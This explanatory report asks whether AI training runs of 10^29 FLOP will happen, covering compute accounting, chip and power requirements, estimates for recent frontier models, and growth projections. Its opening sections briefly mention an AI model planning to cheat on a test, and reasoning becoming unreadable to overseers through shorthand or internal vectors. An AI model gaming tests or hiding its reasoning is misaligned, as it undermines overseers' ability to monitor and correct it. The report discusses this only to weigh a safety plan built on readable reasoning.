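# Training Runs of 10^29 FLOP and the Prospects for Superhuman AI That Reasons in Text

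## What a training run of 10^29 FLOP is, and why it matters for AI that reasons in text

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train. A run of 10^29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger. Nobody has attempted one, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, concluded in 2024 that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be technically feasible by 2030.

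The figure matters for AI safety because some plans for surviving the arrival of very capable AI depend on people being able to read its reasoning. Current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering hard problems. If a model is working out how to cheat on a test, there is a fair chance that the plan will appear in that text. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, developers hold back their opaque systems and use readable ones to research how to make later systems safe. This plan requires an AI that reasons in text and does research better than the best people. According to one extrapolation from benchmark scores, such an AI would appear only after a training run larger than 10^29 FLOP. If that is right and runs of that size never happen, developers won't have the AI they need to carry out the plan.

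### How training works

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. For example, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

Pretraining is the first phase and usually the largest. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which has learned much about language and the world but does not yet follow instructions. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, for example by whether the answer is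 correct or the code passes its tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Today's models learn to use long chains of thought mostly in this phase.

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model because it produces each token in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers, 126 of them in the largest model of Meta's Llama 3 family. A calculation with more sequential steps than one pass allows has to carry intermediate results forward, and the written text is an obvious place to put them. The chain of thought can therefore expose some of the work the model relies on. Designers could instead pass internal vectors from step to step ("neuralese"), which people cannot read directly.

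### Counting the operations

Two quantities fix most of the cost of pretraining: the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. The standard rule is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP. The 6 comes from the accounting of Kaplan and colleagues. Running the model forward on one token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backward through the network, to find how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, another 4N. That makes 6N per token.

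Llama 3.1 405B is a good case to work through, because Meta published the numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

This matches the total that Meta reports, which covers pretraining only. Meta then tuned the model with fairly simple methods and avoided more complex RL, which the team considered less stable and harder to scale.

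The hardware provides a rough independent check. In the main configuration, 16,384 chips each sustained 4×10^14 FLOP per second, or 6.6×10^18 together. At that rate the run would take 67 days. Epoch AI puts the actual duration at 72 days, and some gap is expected because part of the run used only 8,192 chips.

In many recent models, called mixture-of-experts models, N counts only the active parameters, which are the ones used on a given token. Part of such a model is divided into separate blocks, and a router sends each token through only a few of them, so the other blocks do no arithmetic on that token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention. A model with 8x sparsity has eight times as many parameters in total as it uses on any one token, so by this count it takes no more compute to train than an ordinary "dense" model an eighth of its size.

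The rule also undercounts when texts are long and when training uses RL, both of which matter for reasoning models. It omits the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, the fuller formula that Kaplan and colleagues give adds about 4% when the model reads 8,192 tokens at a time and about two thirds when it reads 131,072. In RL, the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing them takes another 2N FLOP per token, which brings the total to at least 8N, and more if training discards some of the attempts.

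The rule can also be used in reverse, to estimate the model size and amount of data that 10^29 FLOP would allow. In Meta's fitted scaling law, the optimal number of training tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53. Extrapolating from Llama 3 gives a dense model of roughly 15 trillion parameters trained on about 1,100 trillion tokens, some 70 times Llama 3's data. Meta fitted that law to runs of at most 10^22 FLOP, so it is a rough guide at best for a run seven orders of magnitude larger. A mixture-of-experts design would also change the split between parameters and tokens.

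### What 10^29 FLOP means in chips

Hardware is usually compared to the H100, an Nvidia chip used in many of the large clusters of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia lists its speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 bits) and 3,958 trillion at 8-bit. Both figures assume that the chip can skip zeros arranged in a regular pattern, a feature that ordinary training does not use. Without it, the speeds are half as high, as the Tübingen ML Cloud notes in its hardware guide, so the chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit and 2×10^15 at 8-bit.

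No run achieves the full speed, since chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Llama 3.1 405B reached a utilisation of 38 to 43% at 16-bit, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. For a run of 90 days the arithmetic is then:

- 90 days is 7.8×10^6 seconds.
- One H100 at 16-bit does 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 3.1×10^21 FLOP in that time.
- 10^29 divided by 3.1×10^21 is about 32 million H100s.

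At 8-bit precision each chip does twice as much, so the number needed falls to 16 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 for all its work, including serving its products. The run would need 9 to 18 times as many, depending on the precision.

A run this large would use newer chips than H100s. Nvidia's Rubin generation entered full production in 2026, and Nvidia rates one Rubin GPU at 17.5×10^15 FLOP per second at 8-bit precision, this time without the zero-skipping. Each GPU contains two compute dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), so one die does 8.75×10^15 FLOP per second. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, each die would do 2.7×10^22 FLOP, so the run would need about 3.7 million dies, or 1.8 million GPUs.

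| Hardware and precision | Peak FLOP per second, per GPU | GPUs for 10^29 FLOP in 90 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1×10^15 | 32 million | 55 GW |
| H100, 8-bit | 2×10^15 | 16 million | 27 GW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4×10^15 | 8 million | 28 GW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5×10^15 | 1.8 million | 6 GW |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35×10^15 | 0.9 million | 3 GW |

The H100 rows use Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts per chip, which includes cooling and supporting equipment. The Rubin rows assume 225 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, plus 10% for networking. NVIDIA's design figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site would lower the 8-bit case to 4.6 GW.

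Numerical precision greatly affects how fast a chip can complete a training run. The count of operations stays at 10^29 in every row, because an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit multiplication each count as one FLOP. But going from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles the speed on the H100 and raises it by a factor of 4.4 on Rubin. Two forecasters who agree about every chip in a future data centre can therefore disagree more than fourfold about the largest run it could do, if one assumes 16-bit and the other 8-bit. Differences in precision also make comparisons with past models less reliable. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit, while Epoch AI expects developers to have switched to 8-bit by 2030. Coarser numbers introduce rounding errors, so an operation at 4-bit may well teach a model less than one at 16-bit.

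The 40% may also be too high for the newer hardware. A Rubin GPU does almost nine times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, but its memory is less than six times as fast, so it should be harder to keep fully used. The 90 days are a convention as well. Epoch AI considers runs of two to nine months, and a nine-month run would need only a third as many chips.

### Where the figure sits among past models

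Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-2 at 1.9×10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-3 at 3.1×10^23. The most recent figure in the table below is a New York Times estimate for the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cited in *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026).

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Runs of this size that fit into 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9×10^21 | 53 million |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1×10^23 | 320,000 |
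| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2×10^25 | 5,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8×10^25 (pretraining only) | 2,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | just over 100 |

GPT-3 was about 160 times larger than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was about 65 times larger than GPT-3. After GPT-4, model names no longer reliably indicated size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern, but OpenAI did not pretrain it at that scale.

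Epoch AI notes that its 2×10^29 FLOP exceeds GPT-4's training compute by the same factor as GPT-4's exceeds GPT-2's. It suggests that the gain in ability might be as drastic as the one from GPT-2, which could produce passable paragraphs, to GPT-4, which could solve many professional exam problems. The comparison is suggestive, but equal ratios of compute need not bring equal gains in ability. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rather than its ability. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, 5,000 times more compute lowers the loss by about a third, provided data and model size grow to match, though they expected the curve to flatten eventually. Nobody has a well-tested formula for predicting how much a one-third reduction in loss would improve a model's ability to do research.

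The figure 10^29 is also just a round number. It is near the top of what several projections allow for 2030 and near the bottom of what some people think a superhuman text-reasoning model would require, so it tends to come up in arguments about both how much compute will be available and how much is needed.

### Possible, likely, necessary, readable

Discussions of very large runs often slide between four questions that call for different evidence.

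Whether such a run is possible depends on electricity, chips, training data and the time that signals take to cross a large machine. Epoch AI's estimate of 2×10^29 FLOP addresses only this question. It assumes that a single developer can obtain perhaps 10 to 40% of the relevant power and chips, and its error bars are wide. Based on power alone, the range for a run spread over several sites is 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP, so even 10^29 is not assured.

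A developer could have everything required for a training run of 10^29 FLOP and still decide that the money would earn more elsewhere, such as in serving existing models or running many smaller experiments. Governments could also intervene. Epoch AI says that scaling this far depends on companies' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't analyze that decision thoroughly. People who quote the feasibility estimate as a forecast overlook the question of whether anyone will choose to do the run.

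To judge whether superhuman AI that reasons in text needs a training run of 10^29 FLOP, forecasters look at how performance on research-like tasks has risen with compute and estimate how far the trend will continue. What a given number of FLOP can achieve also changes over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If algorithms improve tenfold, a task that would have taken 10^29 FLOP takes 10^28, and whether the larger run happens matters much less.

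The size of the run alone does not determine whether people will be able to read the resulting model's reasoning. A larger model may solve more of a problem in a single forward pass and write down less of its reasoning, or RL may push its chain of thought towards shorthand that people cannot follow. Its developers may also have replaced written reasoning with neuralese before the run begins. In any of these cases, the run could succeed in every other respect and still not produce the transparent researcher that the safety plan depends on.

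The pessimistic argument from the opening holds only if a run of 10^29 FLOP is necessary and does not happen. If a tenth of that compute would suffice, the difficulty of reaching 10^29 FLOP does not support the argument. The case for the plan is more demanding than it first looks, because it needs readable reasoning to hold up whatever the answers to the compute questions are.

The answers also affect each other. Superhuman research may require far less compute if the AI doesn't have to reason in text. If a model that reasoned in internal vectors reached the same level with a tenth of the compute, a company would have a strong commercial reason to build it instead, and the larger, readable model might never get funding even though the chips for it existed.

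## The largest runs so far and where their growth leads

AI companies seldom disclose how much compute they use for a training run, so most available figures are outside estimates, the majority from Epoch AI. According to these estimates, the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the first run of 10^29 FLOP would come around 2029. But the largest known runs of 2026 seem to fall short of that pace, and some of what sustained it can't continue indefinitely.

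### Estimating a run that nobody has disclosed

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The certainty of each estimate depends on what the developer revealed.

Compute estimates are best when the developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as with Llama 3.1 405B, because Epoch AI can then apply the 6ND rule. If those numbers are secret but hardware details have leaked, it can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the utilisation. For GPT-4, leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that about 25,000 A100s (the Nvidia chip before the H100) ran for 90 to 100 days. An A100 does roughly 3×10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At a utilisation of about a third, that comes to 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's figure. Sometimes the only evidence is the cost of training. Comments from Anthropic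 suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI infers between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

When even the cost is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off how much compute would produce the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Because algorithms improve over time, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

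To test this method, Epoch AI left out models with known training compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6×10^25 FLOP, compared with an actual 3.8×10^25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

The method fails for the models that matter most now. RL and long chains of thought raise a model's scores by much more than they raise its training compute, so Epoch AI does not apply the curves to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Nearly every leading model since those two has been a reasoning model. Estimates of these models' training compute are therefore mostly guesses about how many chips a company had and how many it could spare.

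### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | chips and time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | benchmarks and some hardware details |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | benchmarks |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | chips, time and statements from xAI |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4×10^25, perhaps far more | benchmarks |
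| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | speculative, by comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5×10^26 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | 5×10^26 to 1.3×10^27 | guess from chips, pretraining only |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | about 10^27 | guess from chips, pretraining only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | press figure, from Epoch AI estimates |

Reasonable estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute span a tenfold range. The lowest, based on its benchmark scores, is three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI has elsewhere used rough costs of $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $500 million for training Grok 4. At Grok 4's price per operation, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 2×10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI had used 100,000 H100s at 8-bit for three months, the total would be 6×10^26. The lowest estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that GPT-4.5 scored as well as a typical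 model of its size, and GPT-4.5 was widely seen as a disappointment.

The figures for Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 are outside guesses. The higher one is based on the 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing that a leading AI company had in late 2025, assuming 300 megawatts of it went to pretraining. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, which in three months at 40% utilisation would do 1.3×10^27 FLOP at 8-bit precision, or half as much at 16-bit. The lower one, for Mythos, is based on Amazon's cluster of around 500,000 Trainium 2 chips. If Anthropic used a third of the cluster for three months at 30% utilisation, the total is 5×10^26 FLOP. Both calculations are sensible, but they depend on the share of available computing used for the training run, which nobody outside the companies knows.

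In *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of the New York Times article, Bhatia (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's total training compute at more than 50 million times that of GPT-1 in 2018. These numbers come from Epoch AI, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), so they are not an independent check on Epoch AI's other estimates.

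A rumour about the model's size is consistent with the figure but is weak evidence for it, because compute can't be estimated well from total parameters without knowing the sparsity. Before the release, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported a leak that Astra had about 10 trillion parameters, in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*. With 8x sparsity, 1.25 trillion of them would be active. At 120 training tokens per active parameter, a plausible ratio for such a model, the 6ND rule gives 1.1×10^27 FLOP. With 30x sparsity and 240 tokens per active parameter, it gives only 1.6×10^26. The same leak described a still larger OpenAI pretraining run, called "Doug", due later in the year. The table omits Doug, Gemini 4, Grok 5, GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Fable models because any estimates for them would be even weaker than the guesses above.

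Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Recent growth looks slower. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025 would have put the largest run at 2.5×10^27 FLOP in mid-2026 and around 3.7×10^27 by October, but the best available figures for 2026 are 10^27 to 1.3×10^27. This is some evidence that growth has slowed, but not proof, because one estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two and an unreleased model may be larger than any public one. OpenAI's models provide further evidence, since their training compute grew about 48-fold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, or 3x a year.

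### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

The clearest break in the growth of training compute came in August 2025 with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it was the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor. The comparison covers the final training run, including RL, but not experiments. Epoch AI thinks that with experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

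The main cause was that developers found a better use for the money. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Then they found ways to train models to reason, and tripling the compute used after pretraining became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of reasoning training matches the performance that had taken $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of later training. Epoch AI acknowledges that the tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark, but it would have to be very far off for the old split to make sense.

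This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new training to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI suggests that doing so would have taken more time and experiments. The attempts that a model writes out during RL take more compute on a larger model, and developers have to test the method at each new scale and collect suitable problems. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were outperforming its own at coding, and a smaller base model was quicker to work with.

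Chips were also in short supply. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its GPUs for three months while still serving customers and running experiments, a prospect Josh You called "pretty irresponsible".

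The importance of serving costs is harder to judge. A developer pays for training once, but it pays to run the model's active parameters on every token a customer sends or receives. *GPT 4.5* lists OpenAI's prices for that model as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which are 15 and 10 times the prices for GPT-4o. Few customers will pay that much for a model that isn't clearly better at their work. Epoch AI mentions serving costs only as a possible further reason, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller one to imitate it.

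These causes were mostly temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of the pretraining budget, it would match pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling it would take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run, so developers could no longer get large gains from little extra compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

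That seems to have happened. Astra's total of nearly 10^27 FLOP is well above 6×10^26, the top of the range for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which confirms that OpenAI scaled up pretraining but doesn't give the split between pretraining and RL. If RL made up a third of the total, for example, pretraining would be under 7×10^26 FLOP, not much more than Grok 4's whole run. You's forecast was that there would be no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. He was either about a year too pessimistic or not wrong, depending on that split and on whether the higher guesses for Mythos and GPT-5.5 are right.

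So pretraining probably grew again in 2026, but that growth does not seem to have made up for the pause. The GPT-5 episode also matters for forecasts of a 10^29 FLOP run, because OpenAI chose a smaller run when a different use of compute had better returns, and it got a better model. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even while the largest runs grew 5x a year. For much of that time, the largest runs were not producing the best models.

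### When growth would reach 10^29 FLOP

If the largest run today takes C FLOP and the largest run grows by a factor g each year, the wait for 10^29 FLOP in years is

ln(10^29 / C) / ln(g)

Grok 4 was trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, so a 10^29 FLOP run would be 200 times larger. If training compute grows 5x a year, a run that size would come ln(200)/ln(5) ≈ 3.3 years after mid-2025, in late 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and growth rates.

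| Starting point | 5x a year | 4x a year | 3x a year | 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4: 5×10^26, mid-2025 | late 2028 | spring 2029 | spring 2030 | early 2041 |
| High guess for 2026: 1.3×10^27, mid-2026 | early 2029 | summer 2029 | mid-2030 | mid-2039 |
| GPT-6 Astra: 10^27, autumn 2026 | summer 2029 | early 2030 | late 2030 | mid-2040 |

The 5x column uses Epoch AI's estimate, and the 4x column uses the low end of its interval. The 3x column uses OpenAI's pace since GPT-4, and the 1.4x rate might apply if spending stopped growing and only the chips improved. Growing 1.4x a year from the high guess for 2026, the largest runs would reach 10^29 FLOP in about 13 years.

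The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure, which is fortunate because the starting figures are poor. At 5x a year, a 2.2x error in the starting figure, typical of the benchmark method, moves the date by only six months, and a fivefold error moves it by one year. At 1.4x a year, the same 2.2x error moves it by more than two years. Growth of 1.4x a year rather than 5x delays the date by a decade. Whether Mythos took 5×10^26 or 1.3×10^27 FLOP therefore matters mainly as evidence of how fast runs are growing now.

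GPT-4's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the high guess for 2026 is for 8-bit, so part of the growth between them may come from the switch to lower precision, which developers can't repeat many times.

The dates also mark when the largest run in the world would reach 10^29 FLOP, and at that point only one company might have such a model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass a given threshold. It first projects the largest run in each year from spending, the price-performance of chips and the length of runs. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they were from 2010 to 2024, and samples from that distribution to count those above the threshold. The count covers notable public models and treats a base model and its later variants as one.

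| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models a year near the largest run (over 10% of its compute) in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

The median projection is that about 30 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The conservative projection is about 10, and the aggressive one is about 80.

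The third column is the useful one for a threshold as high as 10^29 FLOP. The median scenario assumes growth of 4.6x a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, the largest run would be roughly 5×10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, so about 11 models that year would exceed 5×10^28 and somewhat fewer would exceed 10^29. Starting from the high guess for 2026 instead would roughly halve the largest run. In the conservative scenario, the largest cluster costs less than a sixth as much as in the median scenario. The chips and the length of runs are the same in every scenario, so the largest run would be about 7×10^28 FLOP, and no model would reach 10^29.

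Whether there are 3 models near the frontier or 56 also matters for the safety plan, because three developers might conceivably agree to hold back their opaque systems, but dozens seem much less likely to.

These counts are better treated as illustrations than as forecasts. When Epoch AI first extended the trends to 2030, the projected runs in its median and aggressive scenarios together needed more power than it thought the world could supply, so it lowered the spending in both.

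### What the growth is made of

A fitted growth rate describes past growth but gives no reason to expect it to continue. Whether it continues depends on its components, each of which grows more slowly than 5x a year. In Epoch AI's projection, spending on the largest cluster grows about 3x a year, and cheaper computation and longer runs together supply the remaining factor of about 1.5.

Training runs will probably stop getting longer before the other sources of growth end. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to training time and thinks an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027, since at some point it is better to wait for faster chips than to keep an old run going. If that third means a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, losing it would cut growth from 5x a year to about 2.9x. (This implies that training time contributed about 1.7x a year, not the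 1.5x given above, but the two analyses cover different periods.) Starting from 1.3×10^27 FLOP in mid-2026, the largest run would reach 10^29 FLOP in late 2029 instead of early 2029 if growth slowed this much at the end of 2027. Developers could make up some of the loss by using more chips at once.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Because chips are also getting cheaper per operation, the total compute of a company on this path could grow 4x or 5x a year for a while. This is the best current evidence for the faster columns of the table. However, it covers all of a company's computing, and GPT-5 showed that a company can have much more compute and still choose a smaller run.

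The total supply of computing capacity is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's chip sales data show 8-bit computing capacity growing 2.6x in a year. If the largest run grows 5x a year while the total grows 2.6x, the run's share of the total nearly doubles each year. That share is still small enough to double several times, but by the fourth or fifth doubling developers would have to divert chips from other uses.

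The largest data centres show a similar gap. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month at 16-bit precision. Over three months that is about 1.4×10^27 FLOP, so a single site could already have handled any of the 2026 runs in the table. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, roughly a tenfold increase in two years, or a little over 3x a year. For the largest run to keep growing at 5x a year, developers would have to run it for longer, use lower numerical precision or split it between several sites.

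## Whether there will be enough electricity and chips

A growth rate can't show whether the power stations and chip factories needed to sustain it will exist. Epoch AI made the main bottom-up attempt to find out in August 2024, in the study that produced its figure of 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI estimated how much electricity and how many chips the industry would have by then, what share one developer could get, and how large a run that share would support. It concluded that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. Supply seems to have grown faster since the study than Epoch AI projected, and a run of 10^29 FLOP now looks physically possible around 2030, though it would need a much larger share of the world's AI hardware than frontier runs have used so far.

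### How the estimate works

Epoch AI projected the supply of each input from the plans and forecasts of utilities, chipmakers and analysts, then estimated how much of it a single run could get. At the start of 2024, Google probably had the largest stock of AI chips, about a third of the world total. Epoch AI assumed a developer in this position could put 80% of its chips into one run, or 26% of the world total, with a range of 16 to 40%. It assumed 8-bit precision and runs of two to nine months to convert power or chips into FLOP.

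| Limit | What one run could get in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US regions | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |

A run of 10^29 FLOP is well inside both power ranges and at the bottom of the chip range. On these estimates, a power shortage could easily prevent the run, but a chip shortage probably wouldn't. Epoch AI thought training data and signal delays were less likely to be the limit, though its data estimate was the most uncertain.

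The ranges are 80% confidence intervals. Epoch AI gave each uncertain number a range of values and correlated some of them, so that, for example, fast growth in chip production tends to go with fast growth in power. Two of the correlations appear to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasons that developers would train for longer if power or chips were scarce, but the correlations it lists are positive, which pairs long runs with plentiful supply. This would make the ranges too wide but shouldn't move the middle much.

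### Why 5,000 times the compute needs only 200 times the power

Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 16,000 H100s, which at 1,700 watts each need 27 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI expected the largest run of 2030 to be 5,000 times larger, but it also expected several changes to hold down the power. Chips were doing 1.28 times more computation per watt each year, which compounds to about 4 times by 2030. The switch from 16-bit to 8-bit precision would give another factor of 2. Runs were also getting 20% longer each year, so by 2030 they would last 3 times as long. The power needed is then

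27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

which Epoch AI rounds to 6 GW. All US data centres together were drawing a little over 20 GW on average when it wrote, and a large aluminium smelter, one of the most power-hungry kinds of factory, takes about 1 GW.

The fourfold gain in chip efficiency that Epoch AI expected by 2030 was more or less available in 2026. A 90-day run of 10^29 FLOP at 8-bit precision would take about 27 GW on H100s and 6 GW on Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The Rubin figure leaves out cooling, which would raise it to perhaps 7 GW. If efficiency kept improving at 1.28x a year, the same run would need only about 3 GW in 2030. That may be too optimistic, because much of Rubin's gain came from specialising in low precision. At 16-bit precision, it needs half as much power as the H100.

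Run length is the weakest of the assumptions. A longer run spreads the energy over more time without reducing the total, and tripling Llama's 72 days would make a run last seven months. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites reports that frontier runs have stabilised at around two months and expects them not to get much longer.

This seems to explain why the two reports differ. *AI in 2030* projects a run of 10^29 FLOP on current trends, half the size of the one in the 2024 study, yet estimates that it will need about 10 GW. Halving the compute in the formula above gives 2.8 GW, and removing the factor of 3 for longer runs raises that to 8.4 GW. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI got the 10 GW figure by extrapolating the growth in power use, which has been 2.1x a year.

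Other forecasts are similar. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) projects that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW if power use keeps growing at its current rate, and estimates that US construction can probably support runs of about 10 GW. A joint report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) forecasts more than 4 GW for a leading run, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. These forecasts draw on much of the same data and some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

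### One campus or several

The easiest way to power a large run would be to put all the chips in one place. Epoch AI estimates that a single campus could draw 1 to 5 GW. The low end is based on Amazon's contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end on Stargate, a 5 GW site that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but finding one for 5 GW would be hard. Few power stations could supply such a campus directly. Epoch AI found only two US plants of more than 3 GW built since 2000.

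Even a 5 GW campus might be too small to finish a 10^29 FLOP run in three months. Epoch AI calculated that a campus of that size could do 2×10^29 FLOP in a run of over 300 days, but only about 7×10^28 in 100 days. A developer that wanted to finish in three months would therefore need a campus larger than any in the study's range, better chips than Epoch assumed, or several sites.

For a training run spread across several sites, the study starts with the capacity of all US data centres, which was about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 GW by 2030. Data centres for other purposes, such as web services, would grow from 37 GW to about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. A run that got 26% of the AI capacity would have about 8 GW.

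The 30 GW is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes in growth change it a lot. If total capacity grew 10% a year and other uses still took 60 GW, AI would get only 11 GW. At 20% a year, about the rate from 2019 to 2023, it would get 59 GW. AI companies could also outbid other users, which would make the subtraction misleading. This uncertainty is a large part of why the range for distributed runs is so wide.

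### Power is cheap but slow to arrive

Developers can afford to build their own power stations. An H100 costs about $30,000. By Epoch AI's estimate, building enough gas-plant capacity to power it costs $1,500 to $4,000, depending on whether the plant captures its carbon, and running the chip for nine months costs about $2,000 more. Power therefore adds at most about 20% to the cost of the hardware. That figure would rise to 40% by 2030, because the price of computation is falling faster than its power use, but that wouldn't stop a company that had already decided to buy the chips.

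Time is the greater difficulty. New transmission lines in the US take about ten years. New power stations have recently waited an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years. In the 2000s the US added a net 250 GW of gas capacity, or 25 GW a year, which is several times what one very large run would need. Because it was unclear how far determined companies would get around the delays, Epoch AI assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast.

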